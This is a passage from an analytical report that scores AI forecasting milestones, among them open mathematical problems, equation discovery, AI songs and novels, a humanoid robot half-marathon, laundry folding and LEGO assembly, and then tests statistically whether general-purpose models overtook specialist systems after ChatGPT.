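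OpenAI's result came first, so the open-problem milestone dates from 8 September 2026. If someone found a fatal error in that result, the milestone would move only ten weeks later, to the date of the Riemann proof. The credit would then go to a mathematician working with a model instead of a group of agents that people had steered from outside.

### Theorems fit for a top journal

A system could prove a Millennium-level theorem and still not clearly meet the milestone on publishable theorems, because that milestone requires the machine to prove such theorems routinely and autonomously, and also to come up with them.

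OpenAI's October release is the best evidence that it can do so routinely. OpenAI counted 722 manuscripts and Mehta 719, all from the model behind the Navier–Stokes result. Nobody has established how many would meet a leading journal's standard, and OpenAI warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. But if even a few per cent are correct and meet that standard, that is more papers than most mathematicians publish in leading journals in a career.

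It is unclear whether these results are publishable as written. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own work, told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting. A journal might well send it back for that reason. In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, complained of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group to help review and explain new results. But the survey asks about theorems that are publishable, and editors are unlikely to permanently reject a correct solution to a famous problem because the first draft was unreadable.

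The larger gap is in choosing the theorems. In the Navier–Stokes case, people picked the problem from a list that other people had drawn up 26 years earlier. Deciding what is worth proving is a large part of a mathematician's work, and there is no good public evidence of a machine doing it at this level. The milestone is therefore unmet under the strict reading, which requires the machine to choose the theorems. Under the lenient reading, which accepts problems that people have chosen, OpenAI's unreleased model met it on 6 October 2026, some 33 years before the median forecast in the 2016 survey.

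### The laws of a virtual world

The last milestone requires an agent to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it. In the survey's example, a game engine follows Newtonian mechanics exactly, and the agent works out the laws by experiment.

Programs could already find equations in data when the survey went out. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used a process modelled on evolution to recover laws of mechanics from recordings of swinging pendulums. A simpler method appeared a few weeks before the survey, in *Discovering governing equations from data by sparse identification of nonlinear dynamical systems*, by Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016). It looks for a short equation of the form

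ẋ = Θ(x)ξ

where x holds the measured quantities, ẋ is their rate of change, Θ(x) is a list of candidate terms and ξ is the amount of each. For a falling ball the candidates might be a constant, the height, the speed and the square of the speed. The program fits all of them, sets the smallest amounts to zero and fits the rest again until only a few terms remain. If the ball falls without air resistance, just the constant survives, and the program has found that acceleration is the same at every height and speed.

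In these cases, a person chose what to measure and, in the second method, which terms to consider. If such results were enough to meet the milestone, it would have been met before anyone made a forecast about it. Respondents who put it almost 15 years away presumably expected the agent to make more of those choices itself.

AI-Newton comes closer. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave it noisy data from a large set of simulated experiments with balls, springs and other simple objects, but no knowledge of physics. The program defines its own concepts. For instance, if a number keeps turning up as a property of the same object, the program can store that number and use it in later experiments, which is roughly how it arrives at mass. The team reports that the program rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. However, the researchers designed the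 experiments and gave the program measurements, so it didn't have to observe a world. Despite these gaps, AI-Newton, a specialist system, met the milestone under the lenient reading in April 2025.

Language-model agents, by contrast, can plan experiments, but a test with ordinary physics can't show whether they can discover laws, because they have already memorized Newton's. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the laws. In each of its 324 tasks, an agent chooses the settings of a simulated system, observes the results and tries to state the modified law. The best models could often do this in simple cases but got worse as the systems became more complicated, and even a little measurement noise made them much worse. Letting the models run code helped the weaker ones but sometimes harmed the stronger ones, which settled too early on an equation that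 fitted fairly well.

Those models are now more than a year old, and an agent that can run code could also call an equation-finding program, which would make up for its difficulty with noisy data. This combination might well satisfy the strict reading, but nobody seems to have put one in a game engine, let it decide what to throw and measure, and published the resulting equations.

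## Songs, novels and robots

Seven milestones, such as writing a song good enough for the charts or folding a shirt well, depend on an audience or on the physical world, so a computer can't check them as it can a Lean proof. Only one of the seven, the 5-kilometre race, has a date. The medians come from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, except the wiring median, which comes from the 2023 survey.

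| Milestone | Main condition | Forecast median | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 and output it as audio | 11.4 years (late 2027) | No date | No date | None yet |
| Song by a named artist | Experienced listeners can't tell it from the artist's own new song | 10.8 years (early 2027) | No date | No date | None yet |
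| Bestseller | Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* list | 33 years (2049) | No date | No date | None yet |
| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 5.6 years (early 2022) | No date | No date | None yet |
| LEGO | Assemble any set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | 8.4 years (late 2024) | No date | No date | None yet |
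| 5-kilometre race | Beat the fastest runners through city streets on two legs | 11.8 years (spring 2028) | No date | April 2026, Lightning | Specialist system |
| House wiring | Install the wiring in a new home without further human input | 17 years (2040) | No date | No date | None yet |

### Songs for the Top 40

Music generators can treat a song much as a language model treats a sentence. Jukebox, which OpenAI released in April 2020, was one of the first that could generate singing. A four-minute recording contains more than ten million numbers, far too many to predict one at a time, so Jukebox used one network to compress each short stretch of sound into a code from a fixed list. At the highest level of compression, one code replaced 128 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next code from the previous ones and from the lyrics, genre and artist, and further networks turned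 the codes back into sound. The songs had plausible chords and recognisable voices, but they were noisy and rarely repeated a chorus, and each minute of music took about nine hours to generate.

Suno and Udio, two commercial services from 2024, make a complete song within minutes from a short description. They are specialist systems under the four classes because, although one set of weights covers country, opera and heavy metal, it can't do anything outside music. A separate music model is still a specialist system when a chatbot passes requests to it.

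Some AI songs have appeared on Billboard's smaller charts. "Walk My Walk", by the invented country singer Breaking Rust, was No. 1 on Country Digital Song Sales for the week of 8 November 2025, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). The Needle Drop's *AI-generated country song tops Billboard chart* reports that it stayed there for three weeks, above "Choosin' Texas" by the human singer Ella Langley.

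That chart counts only paid downloads of country songs, and so few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales can be enough for first place. The Top 40 normally means the first 40 places on the Hot 100, which combines streams, radio play and sales. "Walk My Walk" had about 3.6 million streams in total when it led the sales chart, while a Top 40 song typically gets several million in the United States each week. Michigan Public's *These three artists are poised to invade the top of the pop charts* (2026) reports that "Choosin' Texas" was No. 1 on the Hot 100 the following July.

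Radio play is somewhat better evidence, because stations choose what to broadcast. Xania Monet, an AI singer, reached No. 30 on Adult R&B Airplay, according to Tubefilter's *AI performers are making it onto the Billboard charts* (2025). But that chart covers one format, and Monet's creator, Telisha Jones, uses the singer to turn her poems into songs, so a person did part of the composing. Mixmag Asia's *AI generated track hits number 1 US Billboard singles chart* adds that Monet reached No. 3 on Hot Gospel Songs and that another AI-assisted act, Enlly Blue, reached No. 15 on a rock sales chart.

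No AI-generated song appears to have entered the Top 40 by the end of 2025. One may still have been good enough, since popularity also depends on promotion and luck. In an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, 14,341 people chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. When listeners could see what others in their group had downloaded, a song could do well in one group and poorly in another. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other outcome was possible. A fair test of AI songs would mix them with new releases from major labels, hide their origin and promote them equally. The milestone has no date without such a test or a Top 40 entry, though a generous scorer who accepts any national Billboard chart could use November 2025.

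### A song in a named artist's voice

In April 2023 millions of people listened to "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that an anonymous songwriter had written and performed, then altered with software to sound like the musicians Drake and The Weeknd. Such software keeps the words, melody and timing of a performance but replaces the tone of the voice with one learned from recordings of someone else. The human performer still supplies the phrasing, which is much of what makes a singer recognisable.

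The dance track "I Run" caused similar confusion in late 2025, when many listeners thought the singer was Jorja Smith. Its makers said they had used Suno to transform a producer's own voice. Neither case meets the milestone, because the system has to produce the song as well as the voice.

Most listening tests of fully generated songs instead measure whether people can distinguish AI music from human music in general. In 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries. According to Deezer, 97% failed to identify which were fully AI-generated. Someone who guessed on each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate is well below chance. Listeners probably shared a mistaken idea of what AI music sounds like, or the tracks were unusually deceptive.

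In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) played listeners pairs of songs, one human and one from Suno, and asked them to pick out the AI song. Listeners did little better than chance when the pairs were random. When the two songs were similar in style, they were right about two-thirds of the time, often because of details in the singing or sound quality. The milestone is closer to the similar-style test but harder for AI, since an experienced Taylor Swift listener knows her voice, her lyrics and her usual collaborators.

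No well-known test has measured whether a singer's experienced listeners can tell generated songs from the singer's unreleased ones, so the milestone has no date under either reading. It may already be feasible, since Jukebox accepted an artist's name as an instruction in 2020. But commercial services now try to block requests that name an artist, and record companies sued Suno and Udio over their training data in June 2024, so a company that could pass the test has good legal reasons not to try.

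### A bestselling novel

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for the 32 milestones that appear in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast for writing a bestseller changed the most, with the typical date about six years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

In early comparisons, fiction written by people scored far higher than fiction written by language models. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues asked ten writing experts to judge 48 short stories with 14 yes-or-no tests of qualities such as originality and character development. Stories from the *New Yorker* passed three to ten times as many tests as those from language models, depending on the model.

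Further training on an author's books can change this result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of leading writing programmes and several AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors. Experts and ordinary readers, 159 in all, compared the passages without knowing their source. The experts strongly preferred the human writing when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a separate version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, somewhat for quality and strongly for style. These versions are adapted general models.

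The passages had at most 450 words, while a novel often has 90,000. A reader of one page can't tell whether the plot holds together, the characters change believably or the prose becomes repetitive. Imitating a celebrated author is also easier than inventing a style that readers want more of.

Even a complete AI novel would be hard to score, because the bestseller list measures sales, while the survey question is about quality. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a crime novel, *The Cuckoo's Calling*, as Robert Galbraith. It had sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain when a newspaper revealed her authorship, and it then topped the bestseller lists. If "good enough" refers only to the text, the novel met the standard before it became a bestseller. Conversely, people might buy a novel advertised as the first by an AI out of curiosity. To demonstrate the milestone convincingly, a publisher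 would need to release an AI novel under an ordinary pseudonym and promote it like a human author's debut. The milestone has no date, whether it is judged by quality or by sales.

### The 5-kilometre race

Two half-marathons for humanoid robots in Beijing provide most of the evidence on running. In 2025 only 6 of 21 robots finished, and many fell, spun out of control or had their heads fall off, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* describes engineers at that race running after the robots with computers in their hands. A year later, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone maker Honor, beat the human world record by almost seven minutes.

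| | 2025 winner | 2026 winner | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning | Jacob Kiplimo |
| Time for 21.1 km | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |
| Average time per kilometre | 7:37 | 2:23 | 2:43 |

Liu and Hu's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) reports that about 300 robots from more than 100 teams took part in 2026, and over 45% finished. Roughly 40%, including Lightning, steered themselves, and people piloted the rest by remote control. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a second Honor robot, under remote control, crossed the line first in 48:19. The organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, according to Our China Story's *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record!*. This raised the second robot's time to about 57:59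 and gave Lightning the title. Lightning's 50:26 is the figure to use here, because a remote-controlled run is poor evidence for an AI milestone.

#### Whether 21 kilometres settles the question of 5

The human road record for 5 kilometres is 12:49. Lightning averaged 11:57 per 5 kilometres. Its pace may have varied, but it must have run at least one 5-kilometre stretch faster than the record. If each of the first four stretches had taken 12:49 or longer, Lightning would have needed at least 51:16 for the first 20 kilometres, which is more than it took for the entire race.

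Shorter races also suggest that speed is no longer the obstacle. At the robot games in August 2026, the winning robot ran 1,500 metres in 2:21.64, compared with a human record of 3:26, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*. The winning time a year earlier was 6:34.40. The games were held in an arena, so the half-marathon is better evidence of how well robots run on streets.

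The larger doubt is how much help Lightning had. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) describes how it hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up. The robots ran a course that their teams had mapped and rehearsed, with support crews behind them. SA Instrumentation & Control's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026) mentions battery changes of about ten seconds. A 5-kilometre race might need none, and the handlers' help slowed Lightning down more than it helped, unless the robot could not have got up by itself.

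The human runners in Beijing were not the fastest either. They followed the same route in separate lanes, and their winner took 1:07:47, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record*. Under the lenient reading, which accepts a comparison with the record and ignores the help, Lightning met the milestone on 19 April 2026, about two years before the median date. Under the strict reading, the milestone has no date, because no robot appears to have beaten elite runners in a street race without assistance. The official times come from the organisers, a development agency that wants to promote Chinese robots, but thousands of people watched the event.

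#### A body and a controller for running

Hardware contributed a lot to Lightning's success. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that cooling had been the main limit on long runs. Honor adapted a liquid-cooling system from its phones. The company also gave the robot large hip and knee motors, light shins and feet, and a thin upper body, since a heavy foot wastes energy at every step.

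Honor has published little about the program that moves the legs. Alan Fern of Oregon State University thinks it probably relies on the technique that he and his colleagues used for Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran 5 kilometres outdoors in 2021 in about 53 minutes. The technique works roughly as follows:

1. A simulated robot tries movements and earns a reward for keeping the requested speed and staying upright, with a penalty for wasted energy.
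2. The developers vary the ground, the robot's weight and the strength of its motors, so that the controller doesn't depend on one exact set of conditions.
3. They copy the trained controller to the real robot, which uses its joint and balance sensors to choose each movement.

Lightning is a specialist system. The method is general, but the trained controller moves only that robot. Fern calls the robots' navigation "specialized autonomy" and compares it with a car that can follow a lane.

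Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, dismissed the race as a publicity stunt. He argues that spectators wrongly assume the robot can avoid pedestrians and find its way, because a person who can run a half-marathon can do both. The milestone requires only speed over a street course, so his argument doesn't affect whether Lightning met it, but it is a good reason not to treat Lightning as evidence of general ability.

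### Folding laundry

Researchers in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry about six years before one won the race, but the race came first. Cloth is difficult to handle because it has no fixed shape. A crumpled shirt hides its sleeves and corners, and each pull changes how it lies, so a robot can't repeat one stored set of movements.

Nobody seems to have measured how fast the median shop employee folds a T-shirt, but a practised person probably takes well under half a minute. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, took about 25 minutes to fold a towel. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal and colleagues, 2022), also from Berkeley, reports an average of under two minutes for a crumpled garment, with a success rate of 93%. That robot was a specialist system because it used a network trained to choose where its two arms should grip, drag and fling the cloth. Commercial folding machines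 are much faster, but a person usually has to feed in each garment, so the machines don't do the hardest part of the task.

#### Robot policies built on vision-language models

A newer approach is to take a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the internet, and train it to produce movements. The start-up Physical Intelligence presented one such system, π₀, in October 2024. It combined an open model of about 3 billion weights with a smaller network for movement. The company trained it on about 10,000 hours of data from seven kinds of robot, then trained it further on laundry.

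The movement network has to deal with the fact that a shirt can be folded in several good ways. If some demonstrations start with the left sleeve and others with the right, their average is a grab at the middle. π₀ avoids averaging by starting from random noise ε and gradually turning it into one complete sequence of movements. In training, it sees a mixture

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where A is a sequence that a person demonstrated and τ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the demonstration). From x, the camera images and the instruction, the network predicts a direction v. Training reduces ‖v − (A − ε)‖², so v comes to point from the noise towards movements that fit the situation. On the robot, ten small steps in these directions produce up to a second of motion. Different noise can lead to the left sleeve or the right, but either way the result is a coherent plan.

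π₀ could take clothes out of a dryer, carry them to a table and fold them. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a successor, π*₀.₆, had folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. The successor also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. The company said that this more than doubled the rate of work on some of the hardest tasks. But its robots still took minutes over garments that an employee would finish in seconds, and the company chose and ran the tests.

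In August 2025, Figure, another start-up, released a video of its humanoid robot folding towels using a system called Helix. The robot had hands with fingers instead of simple grippers, but Figure gave no success rate or comparison with people. Towels are also much easier to fold than the mix of shirts, trousers and jumpers in a shop.

The laundry milestone therefore has no completion date under either reading, more than four years after the median forecast date. The evidence that robots can fold varied clothes and work for long periods is stronger than the evidence that they are fast enough. Robots are improving quickly, so this may change. A timed contest in which a robot and shop employees fold the same basket of clothes would settle the question.

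### LEGO sets and house wiring

The LEGO milestone requires non-specialised hardware, which rules out the easiest solution, a tool made for the bricks. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has built LEGO designs using ordinary robot arms with a small attachment that grips a brick by its studs and twists it free. The arms place bricks reliably, but the attachment does not meet the hardware condition.

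The start-up Generalist AI came closer to that condition in September 2025, when its two-armed robot looked at a small stack of bricks that a person had made and built a copy with ordinary grippers. But the stack had only a few large bricks, while "any LEGO set" includes sets with tiny parts, gears, axles and printed instructions. A robot that places each piece correctly 99.5% of the time also has only an 8% chance of completing 500 pieces without a mistake, so it would have to notice and repair its mistakes. No public demonstration seems close enough to satisfy even the lenient reading.

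The best evidence on house wiring covers one small part of the job. In 2020 the toolmaker Hilti announced the Jaibot, which drills holes in ceilings at positions from a digital building plan so that workers can hang pipes and cables. A robot that wired a house would also have to pull flexible cable through walls, fit boxes in awkward places, strip and connect the wires, and test each circuit. A language model may be able to state the rules for all this, but no robot appears to have done the work. Employers might also see little reason to automate a job that an electrician can do in days, so the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence here than for laundry that robots cannot do the work.

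### Planning and movement in one robot

A robot may need a specialist controller as well as a general model, partly because the general model can be too slow to control movement directly. In Helix, as Figure described it in February 2025, a model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a compressed summary to a network with 80 million weights, which moves the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. The robot Lightning covers about seven metres in a second, so it would travel most of a metre between decisions if a model as slow as Helix's larger model controlled its legs directly.

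In January 2026 Figure added a third network that runs about 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. Figure trained this network in simulation to imitate human motion, much as developers train controllers for running. The large model can determine that a plate belongs in the dishwasher without computing how each ankle should push against the floor.

Such a robot is an adapted general model under the four classes, because its developers added training and components for controlling a body. The broad training seems to help with laundry and similar tasks. Physical Intelligence found that π₀ usually did better on a new task if it had first been trained on many robots and tasks than if the team trained the same design only on the new task. Lightning had only one task and a course to follow, and it succeeded without a general model.

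## Whether the record shows a shift toward general systems

AI has met 22 of the 39 milestones under the lenient reading and five under the strict one. The table lists those 22 by lenient date, followed by the 17 that have no date. Evidence is strong if the result closely matches the milestone's wording and outsiders have judged it or can check it. It is moderate if the test left a clear gap or the developer ran it alone, and weak if the verdict or the date depends mostly on inference. For undated milestones, the last column separates tasks where AI has fallen short from those nobody seems to have tested properly.

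| Milestone | Lenient date | Strict date | First system (lenient) | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | January 2019 | None | AlphaStar | Specialist system | Moderate |
| Poker | July 2019 | None | Pluribus | Specialist system | Moderate |
| All Atari games | March 2020 | None | Agent57 | General method | Moderate |
| New camera angle | March 2020 | None | Neural radiance fields | Specialist system | Moderate |
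| Grouping images | Mid-2021 | Mid-2021 | NCL | Specialist system | Moderate |
| Simple Python programs | July 2021 | None | Codex | Adapted general model | Moderate |
| Factoid questions | December 2021 | None | WebGPT | Adapted general model | Weak |
| Open-ended factual questions | December 2021 | None | WebGPT | Adapted general model | Moderate |
| Reading aloud | May 2022 | None | NaturalSpeech | Specialist system | Moderate |
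| Transcription | September 2022 | None | Whisper | Specialist system | Moderate |
| Sorting | By February 2023 | None | Purpose-built network | Specialist system | Weak |
| Explaining moves | November 2022 | None | ChatGPT | General-purpose model | Weak |
| Questions with no definite answer | November 2022 | November 2022 | ChatGPT | General-purpose model | Moderate |
| History essay | March 2023 | None | GPT-4 | General-purpose model | Weak |
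| Translation | November 2024 | November 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose model | Strong |
| Laws of a virtual world | April 2025 | None | AI-Newton | Specialist system | Moderate |
| Security flaw | August 2025 | None | AI Cyber Challenge finalists | Adapted general model | Strong |
| Putnam competition | November 2025 | December 2025 (AxiomProver, specialist) | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Adapted general model | Moderate |
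| 5-kilometre race | April 2026 | None | Lightning | Specialist system | Moderate |
| Fine-tuning a language model | 2026 at the latest | None | Claude Opus 4.8 and others | General-purpose model | Weak |
| Long-standing open problem | September 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI's unreleased model | General-purpose model | Strong |
| Publishable theorems | October 2026 | None | OpenAI's unreleased model | General-purpose model | Weak |
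| Go with limited practice | None | None | None yet | None yet | Fell short |
| Angry Birds | None | None | None yet | None yet | Fell short |
| Half of Atari in 20 minutes | None | None | None yet | None yet | Fell short |
| Unfamiliar game | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
| New language | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
| Speech from films | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
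| Phone banking | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
| Recognition from one picture | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
| Payment site | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
| Replicating a paper | None | None | None yet | None yet | Fell short |
| Writing a machine-learning paper | None | None | None yet | None yet | Fell short |
| Top 40 song | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
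| Song by a named artist | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
| Bestseller | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |
| Laundry | None | None | None yet | None yet | Fell short |
| LEGO | None | None | None yet | None yet | Fell short |
| House wiring | None | None | None yet | None yet | No suitable test |

Ten of the 17 undated milestones lack a suitable test, so AI may already be able to do some of them. The milestone on unfamiliar games looks closest to getting a date. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models a harness that stores every past frame of a game and lets the model enlarge any part of one. With it, Claude Opus 5 finished all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 in 7,302 actions, while people playing for the first time needed 17,135. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same harness, also beat novices on a set of 34 browser games. Together,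 the two sets cover a wider range than ARC-AGI-3 alone, but this is still far from a test on randomly chosen computer games.

### Counting before and after ChatGPT

Under the lenient reading, eleven milestones were first met before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and eleven on or after that date.

| | Specialist system | General method | Adapted general model | General-purpose model |
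|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 November 2022 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| From 30 November 2022 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Sorting is in the first row even though its date is given only as "by February 2023". It would belong in the second row only if the network had appeared in the last three months of a period of more than six years.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. It needs two groups. The main version puts adapted general models and general-purpose models together, because both depend on broad training, and puts general methods with the specialists. That makes a = 8 specialist and b = 3 general firsts before the cut-off, and c = 2 and d = 9 after it. If the period made no difference, the probability of exactly this table would be

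P = C(a + b, a) × C(c + d, c) / C(n, a + c)

where n is 22 and C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 165 × 55 / 646,646 = 0.0140. Two more lopsided tables have the same totals, with nine or all ten specialist firsts before the cut-off. Their probabilities are 55 × 11 / 646,646 = 0.0009 and 11 × 1 / 646,646 = 0.00002. The three add up to 0.015, and doubling that to allow for an equally large shift in the other direction gives p = 0.03.

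Other defensible choices change the result.

| Version | Specialist and general firsts before | Specialist and general firsts after | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 8 and 3 | 2 and 9 | 0.03 |
| General methods count as general | 7 and 4 | 2 and 9 | 0.08 |
| Adapted general models count as specialist | 11 and 0 | 4 and 7 | 0.004 |
| Without the 2023 additions | 8 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 0.07 |
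| Each system counts only once | 8 and 2 | 2 and 7 | 0.02 |
| Sorting moves after the cut-off | 7 and 3 | 3 and 9 | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT's two firsts move before the cut-off | 8 and 5 | 2 and 7 | 0.10 |
| Strict reading | 1 and 0 | 1 and 3 | 0.40 |

General systems have a larger share of the later firsts in every row, but whether p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 depends on single verdicts and on choices that reasonable scorers could disagree about. If the unfamiliar-game milestone were credited to a general-purpose model in 2026, the main result's p would drop to 0.01. The strict reading could not have produced a p below 0.05, because it has five milestones and only one is early, so even the most lopsided split possible would have given a p of 0.2.

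The most robust result is for general-purpose models alone, which account for none of the first eleven milestones and seven of the last eleven. Also excluding the 2023 additions leaves p at 0.005. One fair objection is that the cut-off is the release date of a model that met two of those seven milestones, and moving those two to the earlier group raises p to 0.07. However, the same date splits the 22 milestones in half, so someone dividing the list evenly without looking at the systems would have chosen the same cut-off.

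None of these p-values deserves much weight by itself, because AI Impacts did not draw its milestones at random from everything AI might do, and the versions in the table reuse the same few cases.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The wording of the later milestones explains some of the change. AI Impacts had added seven tasks by 2023, most of which only a general agent could plausibly do, and the three that have dates were all first met by systems built on general models. Without those three, general systems were first on six of the eight later milestones, compared with nine of eleven when they are included, so removing them weakens the test mainly by leaving fewer cases.

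Labs may also have stopped building specialists, so that general models met milestones first by default. Atari games offer a way to check, because trained specialists are still available for comparison, though they no longer make the news. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested recent vision-language models on 20 fast Atari games in 30-second runs, pausing the game whenever a model was thinking. For 16 of the games, it also tested downloaded agents that had each been trained on that game alone. These agents scored highest on 14 of the 16, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

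A more serious problem for the count is that general and specialist systems were first at different kinds of task. All 12 general firsts are written tasks, in which the system receives and produces words, code or mathematical notation. Of the ten specialist firsts, only sorting could count as a written task, since the others involve sound, images, movement, game play or measurements. No specialist had met a milestone in prose or code before language models arrived, so the language models did not displace specialists on this list. If sorting is included, there are 13 written tasks, four of which were first met before the cut-off. The probability that the single specialist first would be among those four by chance is 4/13, or 31%. The other nine tasks had no general firsts in either period. When written tasks are separated from the rest, the count gives no statistical support for a shift.

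General systems may have overtaken specialists, or written tasks may have become feasible later than games. The order in which AI met the milestones is consistent with both explanations, and only tasks that both kinds of system attempted can distinguish between them.

### Where specialists and general models attempted the same task

Translation shifted toward general systems. Specialists led until 2023, and general-purpose models won the next two contests, although Google Translate and DeepL were still competing. Translation companies had strong commercial reasons to keep improving their systems, so neglect can't explain the result. The shift in mathematics was faster. A pair of specialist programs reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad in 2024, and OpenAI's general-purpose model reached gold a year later. Specialists still kept pace for a while, as the Putnam results show.

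Speech provides no evidence of a shift toward general systems. General-purpose models now accept and produce speech, but no published test seems to compare them with specialist systems and ordinary listeners under the milestone's conditions.

| Task | First specialist result | General-purpose model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating news at about professional level | 2018 (Microsoft) or 2020 (CUBBITT) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 4 to almost 7 years |
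| Olympiad mathematics at medal level | 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 1 year |
| Transcribing speech in noise | 2022, Whisper | No suitable comparison | Unknown |
| Two-player poker | January 2017, Libratus | None by May 2026 | Over 9 years |
| Atari | March 2020, Agent57 (a general method) | None in tests published in 2026 | Over 6 years |

The lag in translation depends on which specialist result counts as meeting the milestone, because translators who saw whole articles preferred human translations to Microsoft's. The Atari comparison is indirect because the general-purpose models were compared with game-specific agents other than Agent57.

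Poker is a useful case because language models are trained on so much writing about it. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested several models against GTOWizard, a specialist program. Without help, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4. Li and colleagues think a main obstacle is choosing which of several known principles should decide a particular hand. Some mistakes are more basic, as when Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair.

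They then built a program that classifies each situation and shows the model only the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players. The library covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 kinds of hand. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss fell to 5.7 big blinds and Claude Opus 4.6's to 8.0, but both still lost. A general model that uses the library counts as an adapted one.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports that an algorithm from the same family as Libratus's beat every language model tested, but GPT-4o beat two of the three weaker specialist programs, none of which computes a balanced strategy. A specialist's lead in poker therefore seems to come more from computing a balanced strategy than from training only on poker.

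The general models struggled with motion in Atari games. They often misjudged where objects were heading, and some repeated an old sequence of moves even after new frames showed that it had stopped working. In one game, an enemy shot appears and hits the player within about a fifth of a second of game time. Slow thinking can't explain the models' trouble, because play paused while they chose their moves.

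Fu and colleagues deliberately kept their harness simple, and a better one can raise scores substantially. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Han and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 with the official harness. With the same weights, showing it pictures instead of grids of numbers raised the score to 47. Longer limits, a continuous conversation and a place to keep notes brought it to 70, and the full harness brought it to 99. Those games are turn-based puzzles, so the result may not carry over to dodging a shot, but it is a reason to treat the Atari gap as an upper estimate.

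### Whether general systems win only at easy standards

General models might come first only where the required standard is low. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the full wordings of the milestones set standards ranging from a novice to the best players alive. Some milestones have to be classified by judgement. Here, publishable theorems count as a professional standard, and an unsolved problem is grouped with the best in the world because no human has solved it.

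| Standard in the wording | Milestones | No date | Specialist or general method first | General or adapted model first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, amateur or student | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Typical person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Professional or expert | 11 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Best in the world | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| No human standard | 13 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The share of milestones first met by general systems falls as the standard rises, from two of three in the first two rows combined to two of five for the best in the world, but changing the verdict on a single milestone could reverse that trend. Until late 2025, only specialist systems in this record had met a world-class standard. General systems have since met it in the Putnam competition and on the Navier–Stokes problem, although both are in mathematics, where software or trained graders can check a model's practice answers.

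A low human standard also doesn't make a milestone easy. The two novice-level game milestones remain undated because they limit practice. *PlayTrain* (2026) gives a sense of how much practice programs need to match people. Twenty people played eight simple games, and learning programs then tried to match what a person scored in 100 seconds. They succeeded on six of the games. A version of *Flappy Bird* took a million steps of practice, and another game took 81 million.

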